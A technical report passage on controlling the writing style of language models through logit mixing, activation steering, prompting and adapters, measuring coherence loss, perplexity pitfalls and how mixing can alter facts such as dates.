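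The results do not transfer fully to mixing. Real networks rescale their internal states, so at very large α the output no longer depends on the prompt and the cross-entropy levels off. With mixing, the distribution concentrates on the token with the highest ratio q/p as λ grows, and KL(p‖g) keeps growing. Geometric mixing also has a natural reference point at λ = 1, where the output is q itself, whereas the scale of α depends on the length of the steering vector.

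Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing α in two steps. The developer first finds the largest strength at which the text has not clearly degenerated. Below that, the developer chooses the strength that makes the concept most present while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit. The same procedure could narrow a sweep of λ. The limit should be set carefully, because the intended change in style can also raise cross-entropy on ordinary text. For example, a model that has learned to write "quoth" will predict modern prose less well, even if it writes romances well.

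## How much coherence does style control cost, and how is it measured?

Weak style control usually reduces coherence only slightly and sometimes makes the text more fluent. Past a certain strength, which depends on the model and the task, the text breaks down quickly. No single measure detects every kind of breakdown, and some of the worst texts get excellent scores on perplexity, the usual measure.

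### How mixing damages a text

A style model that uses only a few tokens of context can override a base model that uses all of them, producing words that don't fit the wider text. In one of the dialect stories steered with n-gram tables, for example, a "settlement" suddenly appears in a story about a film actor. The phrase fits the words just before it, so someone reading one phrase at a time would hardly notice, but the mismatch raises the base model's perplexity on the whole text. A more specific test uses the base model to score each word twice, once given all the preceding text and once given only the current sentence so far. If "settlement" has a probability of 0.02 given the sentence but 0.0001 given the story, the gap of 5.3 nats indicates that the word fits the sentence but not the story.

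A badly chosen token also becomes context for everything after it, so later predictions get worse and more odd tokens follow. An average over the whole text can hide this, but a plot of surprise (negative log-probability) by position shows it, because the curve keeps climbing after a mistake instead of returning to its earlier level.

Sharpening the next-token distribution can cause loops. Once a phrase has occurred a few times, a language model often gives the next repetition a high probability, and additive mixing raises it further by acting like a lower sampling temperature. Suppose the base model gives the repeating token a probability of 0.6 at each step and spreads the rest evenly over 40 alternatives. Sampling then reproduces a ten-token phrase 0.6 percent of the time. If the style distribution q equals the base distribution p, additive mixing at λ = 1 raises the token's probability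 to 0.989, and the whole phrase recurs 90 percent of the time. This repetition lowers perplexity but can be detected by counting distinct words.

Geometric mixing can also rule out a word that the sentence needs. If the word is a name or a technical term, the text may continue smoothly with something vaguer, and the loss won't show up in perplexity or word variety. Detecting it requires checking for the words themselves, for example by counting how many names and numbers from the prompt appear in the output. Losing function words such as "of" and "the" breaks the grammar and changes the proportions of the parts of speech.

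### A comparison of five control methods

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, measured how five control methods affect fluency. They did not test logit mixing, but much of what they found about measurement applies to any steered text. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3, which has 3 billion. They used two versions of each model: a pretrained one, which continues text, and an instruction-tuned one, which has been trained further to follow requests.

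The main task was to make a model write about a given concept. There were 60 concepts, including carrots, golf and the colour blue. For every combination of model, method and concept, the model wrote 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens from general prompts such as "Tell a story". The methods were:

- Prompting, with an added line such as "You are an expert of carrots".
- Fine-tuning, with a small LoRA adapter trained on 400 sentences about the concept.
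- ITI, an activation-steering method that trains a classifier to separate internal states with and without the concept, then pushes the model's states in the direction the classifier has found.
- CAA, which adds the average difference between the two groups of states.
- Linear AcT, which learns a linear map that moves one group of states onto the other.

Another language model, OLMo2-32B, scored every text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the prompt. To check these scores, the researchers scored 1,200 of the texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them. Agreement, measured by a kappa coefficient (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for relevance. OLMo2-32B gave relevance scores that were too high to replies that only elaborated on the prompt, such as a definition of "belief" in answer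 to "Explain a belief".

On the pretrained models, activation steering added the concept to the text only with a large loss of fluency and relevance, partly because the text became repetitive. CAA had the best balance of the three steering methods. Prompting and fine-tuning beat all three on both concept and fluency. But when the task was to remove toxicity, every steering method did better than prompting and fine-tuning. For that task, the judge's scores agreed with human scores on 172 of 200 texts.

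The instruction-tuned models stayed fluent under steering mainly because it hardly affected them. Their texts were mostly indistinguishable from unsteered ones, although toxicity fell somewhat. A fluency score is therefore hard to interpret without a score for the intended effect. Steering also tended to be less effective in larger models.

This ranking may not carry over to mixing. Activation steering changes an internal state, and later layers can weaken that change. Mixing acts directly on the output probabilities. Messner and Lippincott's n-gram tables, for instance, moved an instruction-tuned Mistral model a long way toward dialect spelling. The task also differs, since a concept such as "carrot" is a subject, not a style.

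### Why perplexity misleads

Macocco and colleagues computed perplexity with a separate model, OLMo2-13B. Four of their sample texts show the problem. The last column gives each text's type-token ratio (different words divided by total words), calculated for this report.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.3 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 | about 0.6 |
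| A young rabbit in a land of twilight dreams of the sun | 17.5 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.86 |

The loop scores best on perplexity and the grammatical question scores worst. The question scores badly because it is short and puts "carrot" in an unusual place. Similarly, the fine-tuned models often had high perplexity because they wrote fluent but ornate phrases such as "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

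Across 48 combinations of model and method, Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0 between average perplexity and average fluency. The type-token ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. It did well because most of the damaged texts in the study were repetitive, and the researchers doubt that it would detect subtler faults. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, since common words recur, so comparisons are fair only between texts of similar length.

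Another measure tracks syntax. Software labels each word's part of speech, and the KL divergence compares the shares of these labels in unsteered and steered text. Suppose unsteered text contains 30 percent nouns, 20 percent verbs, 40 percent function words and 10 percent other words. If steered text falls into a loop that raises nouns to 60 percent and cuts function words to 10 percent, the divergence is 0.35 nats. If a livelier narrative style moves five percentage points from nouns to verbs, the divergence is only 0.01 nats.

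In the study, texts with high divergence tended to express the concept strongly but have little relevance to the prompt, largely because some texts were degenerate. Some divergence is desirable in style mixing, because a style may call for different syntax. Also comparing the steered text with the style corpus would show whether the syntax has moved in the right direction. Neither comparison can detect scrambled word order, because the measure ignores the order of the labels.

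### How coherence falls as strength rises

Before large language models, See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, asked people to rate chatbots steered at different strengths. Their method, weighted decoding, adds w·f(x) to the log-probability of each word, where f is a score such as the word's rarity and w is the strength. This is the additive form with q proportional to exp(f) and λ = w. More than 100 crowd workers chatted with each of 28 versions for six turns and rated it from 1 to 4. These are the results for steering toward rare words, with margins of about 0.1 on each rating:

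| Weight | Average rarity of words | Engaging | Fluent | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 2.41 | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 2.76 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 2.82 | 3.53 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 2.96 | 3.45 | 3.54 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.91 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.39 | 2.54 | 2.87 |

The most engaging version used rare words about as often as people do in the same kind of conversation. Raising the weight from 0 to 6 lowered fluency by 0.19, and raising it from 6 to 8 lowered it by another 0.80. At weight 10, one reply to a law student began "Oh wow!" and continued with unrelated foreign words. No word repeats in the published excerpt, so its type-token ratio is 1, the maximum. Its perplexity would clearly show the incoherence, so the two measures are best used together.

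See and colleagues also trained a version of the chatbot to produce a requested level of rarity, and recommended this approach as safer. At a rarity of about 0.21, however, the two methods scored almost the same for fluency, with 3.43 for the trained version and 3.45 for weighted decoding. The trained version was safer because its narrower range of settings excluded the strengths at which weighted decoding produced nonsense.

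Decoding weights can also improve a text. With the chatbot's original search method, 47 percent of the two-word sequences in its replies repeated ones from its own earlier replies, compared with 5 percent for people. Penalising repeated sequences and blocking repeated content words cut this to below 1 percent and raised fluency from 3.09 to 3.53. The repetition rate within a single reply was only 0.3 percent, so a type-token ratio computed separately for each reply would have missed the repetition across replies.

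In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) called the sudden loss of fluency "attribute collapse" and traced it to an imbalance between style words and other words. They started from a common rule that multiplies the language model's next-token probability p(x) by c(x)^ω, where ω is the control strength. For the first generated token, c(x) = q⁺(x) / (q⁺(x) + q⁻(x)), where q⁺(x) is the token's probability under a model of the wanted attribute and q⁻(x) is its probability under a model of the opposite attribute.

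In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the model is continuing "The painting" with positive sentiment. The positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.10 and "of" 0.03, while the negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05, so c is 0.91 for "good" and 0.375 for "of". The rule then favours "good" over "of" by a factor of 84 at ω = 5 and about 7,000 at ω = 10, although "The painting good" is ungrammatical. Zhong and colleagues therefore replace every probability q with −1/ln q before computing c. This changes c to 0.67 for "good" and 0.46 for "of", and reduces the factors to 6 and 40.

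In a sentiment test on GPT-2 Medium, the corrected method produced the requested sentiment 96.8 percent of the time, with a perplexity of 27 and a human fluency rating of 3.96 out of 5. Liu and colleagues' contrast pair reached 94.7 percent, with a perplexity of 52 and a fluency rating of 3.02. Without the correction, the method ended one negative film review with "wasted wasted wasted wasted".

The example does not fully explain why the correction works, because the test used ω = 140, at which even the smaller ratio would favour "good" by a factor of about 10²². Zhong and colleagues do not identify the fundamental reason, but they found that the corrected output kept more tokens that were likely under both the base model and the attribute. At high strength, about 10 percent of the 200 most likely output tokens were also among the top 200 for both, compared with 1 percent without the correction.

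Even with the correction, perplexity kept rising with ω when there were fewer than 500 training texts per attribute, but it stayed stable when there were more than 1,000. A style corpus from one person may well contain fewer than 500 texts.

Zhong and colleagues replace the probabilities with an expression that, used this way, mostly narrows the differences between words. Messner and Lippincott's later bonus for n-gram tables uses the same expression but adds it to the logits.

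### Guidance in masked diffusion models

More recent measurements come from masked diffusion language models. Such a model starts with a fixed number of blank positions and fills some of them at each step until none remain. It can use the words on both sides of a blank to predict what goes there, while a token-by-token model writes from left to right and can use only the words to the left. An early step may set a word near the end of the text, and later steps then have to fit the rest around it.

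Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, applied classifier-free guidance to LLaDA-Instruct, a model of this kind, with 64 positions and 64 steps. Their weight w multiplies the difference between the logits with and without the prompt, and the software adds the result to the logits with the prompt. Ordinary prompting is therefore w = 0, and w equals λ − 1 in the notation used for guidance above. GPT-2 supplied the perplexities:

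| Task | w = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include 3 keywords | 43 | 32 | 37 | 45 | 124 |
| Include 4 keywords | 43 | 35 | 42 | 52 | 128 |
| Include 5 keywords | 38 | 30 | 36 | 50 | 110 |
| Include 10 keywords | 40 | 32 | 37 | 51 | 128 |
| Length | 255 | 121 | 125 | 257 | 1,364 |
| Sentiment | 84 | 31 | 36 | 53 | 132 |
| Several constraints | 75 | 35 | 40 | 55 | 130 |

Perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of w = 0.5 on all seven tasks, and at w = 4 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times that minimum. Weak guidance also made texts more likely to satisfy the request. The share that met the length requirement rose from 33 percent at w = 0 to 88 percent at w = 0.5, then fell to 57 percent at w = 4. With ten keywords, success peaked at w = 2, where perplexity was already well above its minimum, so the weight that best satisfies a request can be higher than the one that gives the most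 fluent text.

Perplexity is the only fluency measure in these tests, so some of the improvement at w = 0.5 could come from blander or more repetitive wording. The curves resemble those for token-by-token models, where very strong guidance also damages the text, but the best weight may differ.

Zhou and colleagues found that they could switch guidance off partway through generation with little loss of control. They estimated the switching point separately for each prompt, and success was at most about three percentage points lower than with full guidance on each of the 13 tasks in the wider study. Perplexity improved on 11 of the 12 tasks where they could compare it. On the keyword, length and sentiment tasks, more than half of the positions were typically still blank at the switch. A comparable schedule for style mixing would lower λ after the opening sentences and rely on the style already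 in the prefix to influence p. These results do not show whether that would work, because a token-by-token model has not yet fixed any later words when λ falls.

The same study provides direct evidence that early mistakes do lasting damage. Zhou and colleagues took texts that had failed their constraints, blanked three filled positions and resumed guided generation. Success rose from 23 percent to 37–41 percent, depending on how they chose the positions, and perplexity fell from 195 to 132–174. The basic token-by-token loop cannot revise earlier words.

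### Imitating a real author

Prompting usually keeps text fluent, but it can leave the style almost unchanged. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* measures this shortfall, as does *PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026), a fuller account of the same experiment. Blog posts that Qwen 3 32B wrote without any information about the author scored 0.484 for similarity to that author's real posts. Adding five sample posts and an instruction to match their style raised the score to 0.508. Real posts by the same author scored 0.756, so this closed only about 9 percent of the gap.

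The prompts did affect the model's style. When Sawant compared generated posts, two meant for the same author were more alike than two meant for different authors in about 92 percent of comparisons. When he compared generated posts with real ones, the intended author scored higher than a wrong author only 63 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. The model thus wrote in several recognisable variants of its own style, none close to the human authors. In a smaller test with ten people, GLM-4 32B also scored below the level for two different human authors.

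The similarity measure was trained on human writing, so it may give generated text lower scores partly because it is machine-made. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the measure can still distinguish the intended authors within generated text. The experiment did not test fine-tuning or mixing.

It also shows the danger of using a language model to judge style. The judge listed an author's traits, then checked each generated post for them. Posts written from a model-made profile of the author matched 54 percent of the traits, while the author's own posts matched 43 percent. The profile and the judge's list came from similar requests to a language model, so posts scored higher for following that kind of description. In Macocco and colleagues' study, by contrast, the judge rated fluency, and its ratings had to agree with human scores.

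Adapters can bring the style closer to a target author's. *AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate adapter for each of ten authors with plenty of text. To imitate a new author from 16 short texts, it combines the adapters of the most similar authors, weighting each adapter separately at each layer. This mixes changes inside the network, not output distributions. Training rewards rewrites that match the new author's style and keep the source's meaning.

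The best version of AuthorMix used four adapters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Human raters compared its rewrites of 50 literary sentences with those of GPT-5.1, which received the 16 texts in its prompt. AuthorMix scored 0.89 out of 1 for fluency and GPT-5.1 scored 0.77. For style, where 0.5 was the reference level, AuthorMix scored 0.63 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.40. They did not differ significantly in how well they preserved meaning. The style result is the least certain, because the raters often disagreed and their ratings did not correlate with the automatic style score used in training.

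When Thillainathan and colleagues combined more adapters, a joint score for style and meaning rose from about 0.17 with one adapter to 0.34 with four, then declined with seven or more. The score dropped to 0.01 when they allowed only non-negative weights. A single adapter is already a mixture with non-negative weights, so a score so far below 0.17 suggests that training failed, and the result is only weak evidence that negative weights are essential.

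### Mixing compared with the alternatives

The methods differ in what they require as well as in the text they produce:

| Method | Adjusting the strength | Preparation | Added work per token | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Reword the prompt | A description or sample texts | Little, but the prompt is longer | Text only |
| Adapter | Rescale or retrain it | Often minutes to hours of training | None once merged into the model | Model weights |
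| Activation steering | Change one number | Usually a few hundred contrasting texts | Very little | Internal states |
| Mixing | Change λ | A style prompt, a table or a trained style model | A table lookup or at least one more model run | Next-token probabilities |

Prompting is a natural first method to try because it takes almost no effort and rarely harms fluency. It works better for broad qualities such as formality than for one person's writing habits. When a prompt has too little effect, guidance can strengthen it without training.

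For a style that a user needs repeatedly, an adapter is usually the better choice. In AuthorMix, an adapter for one of the original authors took about two hours to train on one graphics processor, and each new author took about 40 minutes more. After training, generating the rewritten text took no more computation than generating ordinary output. Fine-tuning also came closer to Kennedy's style than mixing did in Wang and colleagues' 2017 test, and both prompting and LoRA beat Ahmed's n-gram tables.

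Activation steering takes little compute and did best at suppressing toxicity, but it is a doubtful choice for adding a style because it made pretrained models less fluent and had only a weak effect on instruction-tuned ones. Neither Macocco and colleagues nor Thillainathan and colleagues tested logit mixing, so its quality relative to current prompting and adapters remains uncertain. The clearest advantage of logit mixing is that λ makes the strength of the style easy to control. There is also good reason to use it when the style depends on spellings or word choices that a prompt fails to produce, as with nineteenth-century dialect.

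## Does mixing change what the text says as well as how it says it?

Mixing can change the content because it applies the same formula to every token, whether a name, a date or "quoth". A style corpus also reflects its author's subjects, acquaintances and beliefs, and a model trained on it learns these along with the style. If q comes from an eighteenth-century doctor's letters, it may give a high probability to "bleeding" as a treatment for fever. How much of this reaches the output depends on the mixing rule, on λ and on how concentrated each model's distribution is.

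### One date under three mixing rules

Suppose a user asks when the *Titanic* sank, and the reply so far is "It sank in". The base model receives both the question and the reply, but the style model receives only the reply, as in the chatbot styled after President Kennedy. For simplicity, assume the next token is one of 100 years. The base model assigns a probability of 0.901 to the correct year, 1912, and 0.001 to each of the other 99.

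A flat q gives every year a probability of 0.01, as a model might if it had learned that a year comes next but not which one. A confidently wrong q gives 1916 a probability of 0.703 and every other year 0.003. Such a q might come from the memoirs of a naval officer who wrote mostly about ships lost at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

| Style distribution | Rule | 1912, λ = 0.2 | 1916, λ = 0.2 | 1912, λ = 0.5 | 1916, λ = 0.5 |
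|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Arithmetic | 0.723 | 0.003 | 0.456 | 0.006 |
| Flat | Geometric | 0.700 | 0.003 | 0.233 | 0.008 |
| Flat | Additive | 0.901 | 0.001 | 0.901 | 0.001 |
| Confidently wrong | Arithmetic | 0.721 | 0.141 | 0.452 | 0.352 |
| Confidently wrong | Geometric | 0.696 | 0.009 | 0.209 | 0.107 |
| Confidently wrong | Additive | 0.899 | 0.003 | 0.888 | 0.015 |

Greedy decoding would choose 1912 in every row. With the confidently wrong q, 1916 becomes more probable than 1912 at about λ = 0.56 under arithmetic and geometric mixing, and at about λ = 1.25 in the additive form. With sampling, mixing causes errors at much smaller λ. If a reply contained five independent facts like this one, the base model would get all five right 59 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for arithmetic mixing with the wrong q at λ = 0.2.

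The rules also produce different errors. At λ = 0.5, arithmetic mixing often produces 1916, the officer's year. Geometric mixing mostly produces one of the 98 years that are unlikely under both models, which have a combined probability of 0.68 in the mixture. Even the flat q makes errors more likely under geometric mixing, which here acts like sampling from the base model at a temperature of 2.

The additive form preserves the date best, but it also adds less style at the same λ. A fairer comparison sets λ so that each rule gives "quoth" a probability of about 0.32 after '"Stay," he' in the earlier example. This requires λ = 0.36 for arithmetic mixing, 0.5 for geometric mixing and 1 for the additive form. With the wrong q, 1912 then has a probability of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.73 respectively. The additive form still does best, partly because it implicitly lowers the temperature, which favours a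 token to which the base model already assigns a high probability. This would equally favour a wrong token with a high base-model probability.

### What a style model learns besides style

Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, measured how many names a style model takes from its corpus. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama 2 7B on the books of ten authors, then gave the models 50 openings that call for a name, such as a line of dialogue followed by "said". Half of the names from the P. G. Wodehouse model also occurred in its training books, compared with 61 percent for the Jane Austen model.

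They then trained the models again without teaching them to predict people's names. Software marked the names in the books, and the training ignored the model's predictions at those positions. The share of names from the training books fell to 23 percent for Wodehouse and 45 percent for Austen. A classifier trained to recognise the ten authors attributed 90 percent of the Wodehouse texts and 76 percent of the Austen texts correctly, down from 100 percent for both. Some of that drop may be because the classifier had relied on names.

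This experiment used the fine-tuned models without mixing. A name-masked model could still serve as q, and it should be less confident about the wrong name. But the method removes only the kinds of words the software marks, so masking names would not remove the naval officer's 1916.

*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) describes models that learn to recognise authors from texts in which software has masked the words most likely to convey content. The masking hardly changed how well the models recognised authors, which means that much of an author's style must lie outside the masked words. The researchers still knew of no way to remove a document's content completely while keeping its style.

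### Evidence that style and knowledge can be separated

The argument that style can be separated from content rests mostly on comparisons between base models and their aligned versions. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had an aligned model answer 1,000 requests using greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the aligned model's chosen token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7 percent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 percent.

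The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the two models mostly agreed on the word "Chihuahua" and on the dog's weight and length. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mainly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

The study is weaker evidence for style mixing than it may seem. An aligned model starts with the base model's knowledge, unlike a model trained from scratch on a novel. The base model also received the aligned model's words as context at each step, so the comparison doesn't show what the base model would have written after a different opening.

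Changing a small fraction of tokens can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5 32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems. The trained models' next-token distributions were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83 percent of positions for one version and 98 percent for another. Yet replacing a small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices reduced its accuracy to the base model's level. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a style model, changed the distributions at many more positions.

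Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much restyling alone can achieve in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. To make a base model imitate an aligned one, they kept its internal layers fixed and trained only a correction to its last layer, which turns the internal state into logits. The correction is added to the logits, so this is additive mixing with a q computed from the base model's own state. With Llama 2 models, the correction removed all measured toxicity and recovered 58 percent of alignment's gain on school mathematics and 78 percent of its gain on truthfulness.

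In one of the paper's examples, restyling gave the base model almost the same style as the aligned model but not its correct answer. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. The restyled model worked step by step, as the aligned model did, and correctly found the three costs of $204, $160 and $330. It then gave the total as $894 instead of $694, an error of a single token that the aligned model didn't make.

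### Truthfulness under proxy-tuning

Proxy-tuning provides a more direct test, because it mixes the distributions of separate models. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the contrast-pair formula to steer large Llama 2 base models, with the 7B chat model as q⁺ and the 7B base model as q⁻. They tested the result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first two columns of scores are for written answers:

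| Model | Informative % | Truthful % | Multiple choice % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B base | 90.7 | 56.9 | 38.6 |
| 13B with mixing | 91.4 | 90.5 | 57.4 |
| 13B chat | 93.0 | 87.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B base | 93.6 | 60.0 | 42.3 |
| 70B with mixing | 92.8 | 92.3 | 59.2 |
| 70B chat | 93.8 | 85.8 | 68.3 |

Mixing produced more truthful written answers than chat models of the same size did. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that mixing may preserve knowledge better than changing the model's weights. On multiple-choice questions, however, the chat models picked the true answer more often than the mixtures did. The mixtures may therefore be better at avoiding false statements than at identifying true ones.

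When Liu, Han and colleagues varied λ from 0.2 to 2, truthfulness kept rising, but informativeness peaked at 0.4. They suggest that stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often. An answer that makes no claim can't be false, so a truthfulness score alone wouldn't show this loss of content.

Their token analysis partly supports the idea that style and content can be separated. In solutions to mathematics problems, mixing raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where only one result is correct. In the TruthfulQA answers, the words whose probability rose most included "Here", "Additionally" and "While". But the probability also rose for "common", typically in "is a common myth", and for "There" in "There is no scientific". These words look stylistic, but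 they can change an answer's content by turning an assertion into a denial.

Steering a large model with a contrast pair can preserve knowledge that neither model in the pair has. A 7B model trained on trivia questions answered 55.8 percent correctly. A 70B base model steered by that model and the same 7B model without that training answered 62.7 percent correctly, almost as many as the 63.1 percent for a 70B model trained on the same questions. The two small models probably shared many gaps in knowledge, which would largely cancel in the ratio of their probabilities.

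The same formula can also transfer facts. Liu, Han and colleagues trained a small model on recent news articles and used it to steer GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about the news. Accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, although the small model alone scored 37.2 percent. Steering with a contrast pair transfers whatever differs between its two models, so it can transfer an author's beliefs as well as their style.

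### Mixing in text from a corpus

*Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced nearest-neighbour language models, which mix in a distribution drawn directly from stored text. For every position in a corpus, the software stores the network's internal state and the token that came next. During generation, it finds the stored states closest to the current one and builds q from their next tokens, giving closer matches more weight. It then combines p and q by arithmetic mixing.

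Mixing can bring in facts as well as wording, but lower perplexity hasn't reliably led to better facts in generated text. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* found that mixing lowered perplexity, but readers didn't prefer the resulting text. It also compared the names in each generated text with those in the real continuation, and the overlap score was 0.14 without mixing and 0.13 with it.

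Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested the method on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One store held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. They tried λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and kept the settings with the lowest perplexity. These are the results for Llama 2:

| Test | No mixing | Wikipedia store | Mathematics store |
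|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 10.63 | 9.74 | 11.33 |
| Natural Questions, score | 23.18 | 22.53 | 21.14 |
| HotpotQA, score | 22.72 | 22.53 | 21.26 |
| School mathematics, accuracy % | 14.83 | 12.05 | 13.48 |

The questions in Natural Questions and HotpotQA are about facts found in Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia store slightly lowered both scores while improving perplexity. The mathematics store is more like a style corpus because it has little to do with the questions. It lowered the two scores by 2.0 and 1.5 points. With the other two models, neither store lowered either score by as much as 0.7 points, and the Wikipedia store raised one slightly. Losses this small are plausible at low λ, since arithmetic mixing keeps at least 70 percent of the base model's probability for every token.

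Geng and colleagues found that the stored text often supplied words that fit the sentence but not the question. For a question about an actor who had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*, the retrieved tokens were names of actors from *Stargate SG-1* only. When the researchers ensured that the correct answer was always among the retrieved tokens, Llama 3's score on Natural Questions rose from 23.64 to 46.40, so even then fewer than half of its answers would be right.

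A q that encodes more factual information can produce much larger changes. *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the stored text with a small network trained to imitate the retrieved distributions. In a sentence about the launch of HMS *Dreadnought*, the base model gave the correct year, 1906, a probability of 1.57 percent. Retrieval gave it 40.62 percent, and the small network gave it 98.65 percent. Arithmetic mixing with that network at λ = 0.5 would raise the correct year's probability to about 50 percent. A style model that gave a wrong date an equally high probability would have just as much influence.

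Mixing may still be safer than retraining the whole model. Cao and colleagues tested zero-shot performance on nine language tasks, such as judging sentiment and topic. The average score was 67.45 percent for the base model, 69.79 percent with the small network mixed in and 60.84 percent after retraining all the weights on the new domain. About three quarters of the gain from mixing came from a single task, but mixing caused no large loss on any task.

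### The missing measurement

No study found for this report measures factual accuracy at different values of λ with a style distribution as q. The TruthfulQA sweep comes closest, but its q⁺ was a chat model trained to avoid false claims. The hallucination experiment in decoding-time realignment gives only sample outputs. The dialect stories kept a film actor's name, but fragments of the old tales entered the plot.

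Research on rewriting offers suitable measures. In *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Yang and Carpuat (2025) prompted Llama models to rewrite texts in the style of an example. They measured whether the original and the rewrite implied each other, and how many words the rewrite shared with the style example. The second measure can expose content copied from the example, which might otherwise pass for a close match in style. Applying both measures at a range of λ values, and also testing the model on questions it answers correctly at λ = 0, would show how much style a user can add before the facts change.

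### Subtracting a neutral model of the same topic

A contrast pair can cancel the subject matter if both models were trained on texts about the same subjects. In the *Titanic* example, the neutral model might be trained on a modern history of the Battle of Jutland. If it gave the same probabilities as the style model, 0.703 for 1916 and 0.003 for every other year, each ratio would be 1, and 1912 would keep its probability of 0.901 at any λ. A neutral model that gave all the years equal probability would not cancel any of the subject matter. At λ = 1, 1912 would fall to 0.73 and 1916 would rise to 0.19, as in the additive form without subtraction.

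Proxy-tuning tests only part of this remedy. It subtracts the untrained version of the small model, which cancels the gaps in knowledge that the two small models share but not the subject matter q⁺ learned in training. The toxicity experiments with a contrast pair used matched comments, but they measured toxicity and fluency, not factual accuracy. The remedy also requires a second corpus on the same subjects in a neutral style, which may not exist for one person's letters.

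### Masking tokens that the base model finds implausible

A plausibility threshold based on p protects facts to which the base model assigns high probability. If the software discards every token with less than a tenth of the highest base probability, the cutoff in the *Titanic* example is 0.09. Only 1912 remains, so the style distribution cannot change the year.

The threshold helps much less when the base model is uncertain. If p gave 1912 a probability of 0.45 and 1916 a probability of 0.40, both would pass, and additive mixing at λ = 0.5 with the naval memoirs would choose 1916 about 93 percent of the time. The threshold would also discard "quoth", as the contrast-pair cutoff did. Several steering methods use such thresholds, but none of the accuracy tests described here compares results with and without one.

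### Lowering λ where the base model is confident

This remedy has the most experimental support, which comes from switching between two models. In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a large base model wrote until the probability of its most likely token fell below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A small aligned model then supplied one word, and the base model continued. This amounts to setting λ to 1 where the base model was uncertain and to 0 elsewhere.

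The method relies on base models being less certain where alignment would change their choice. In one comparison, a threshold of 0.5 covered only 11 percent of positions but more than 80 percent of those where the aligned model's choice was outside the base model's top three. Fei and colleagues compared nudging with proxy-tuning and with averaging the probabilities of the two models' top five tokens. The table gives the average score on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge, with 200 questions from each:

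| Method | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 48.0 | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Proxy-tuning | 53.2 | 61.2 | 36.3 |
| Nudging | 58.0 | 70.9 | 42.0 |

The large model kept most of its knowledge. On a set of difficult school science questions, the Llama 2 70B base model scored 78.3 percent, the 7B chat model scored 54.1 percent, and the base model nudged by the chat model scored 75.9 percent. However, Fei and colleagues did not evaluate hallucination thoroughly, and they used the small model for instruction following rather than for imitating an author.

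Style mixing would be harder, because a model can be uncertain about a fact and confident about a stylistic choice. If the style model were used only when the base model's highest next-token probability was below 0.4, it could not replace "said" with "quoth" after '"Stay," he', where the base model gives "said" a probability of 0.60. But if the base model were uncertain about an obscure date, the style model would supply it.

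A gradual version would at least partly avoid the first problem. Suppose the software multiplies λ by one minus the base model's highest probability. With arithmetic mixing and a starting λ of 0.5, the weight becomes 0.05 for the *Titanic* date and 0.2 for the word after '"Stay," he'. The date keeps a probability of 0.86 even when q strongly favors a wrong date, and "quoth" rises from 0.05 to 0.20. These figures come only from the two invented examples, and a date would still be at risk if the base model's highest probability were low.

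Switching between models when their predictions diverge has also improved accuracy. *Divergence Decoding*, which switches from a specialised model to a general one at those points, scored 37.5 percent on difficult chemistry questions, compared with 15.3 percent for the specialised model alone and 23.6 percent for the general model. The replaced tokens were mostly connecting words, not chemical terms, so the same rule might leave wrong names and dates in place in style mixing.
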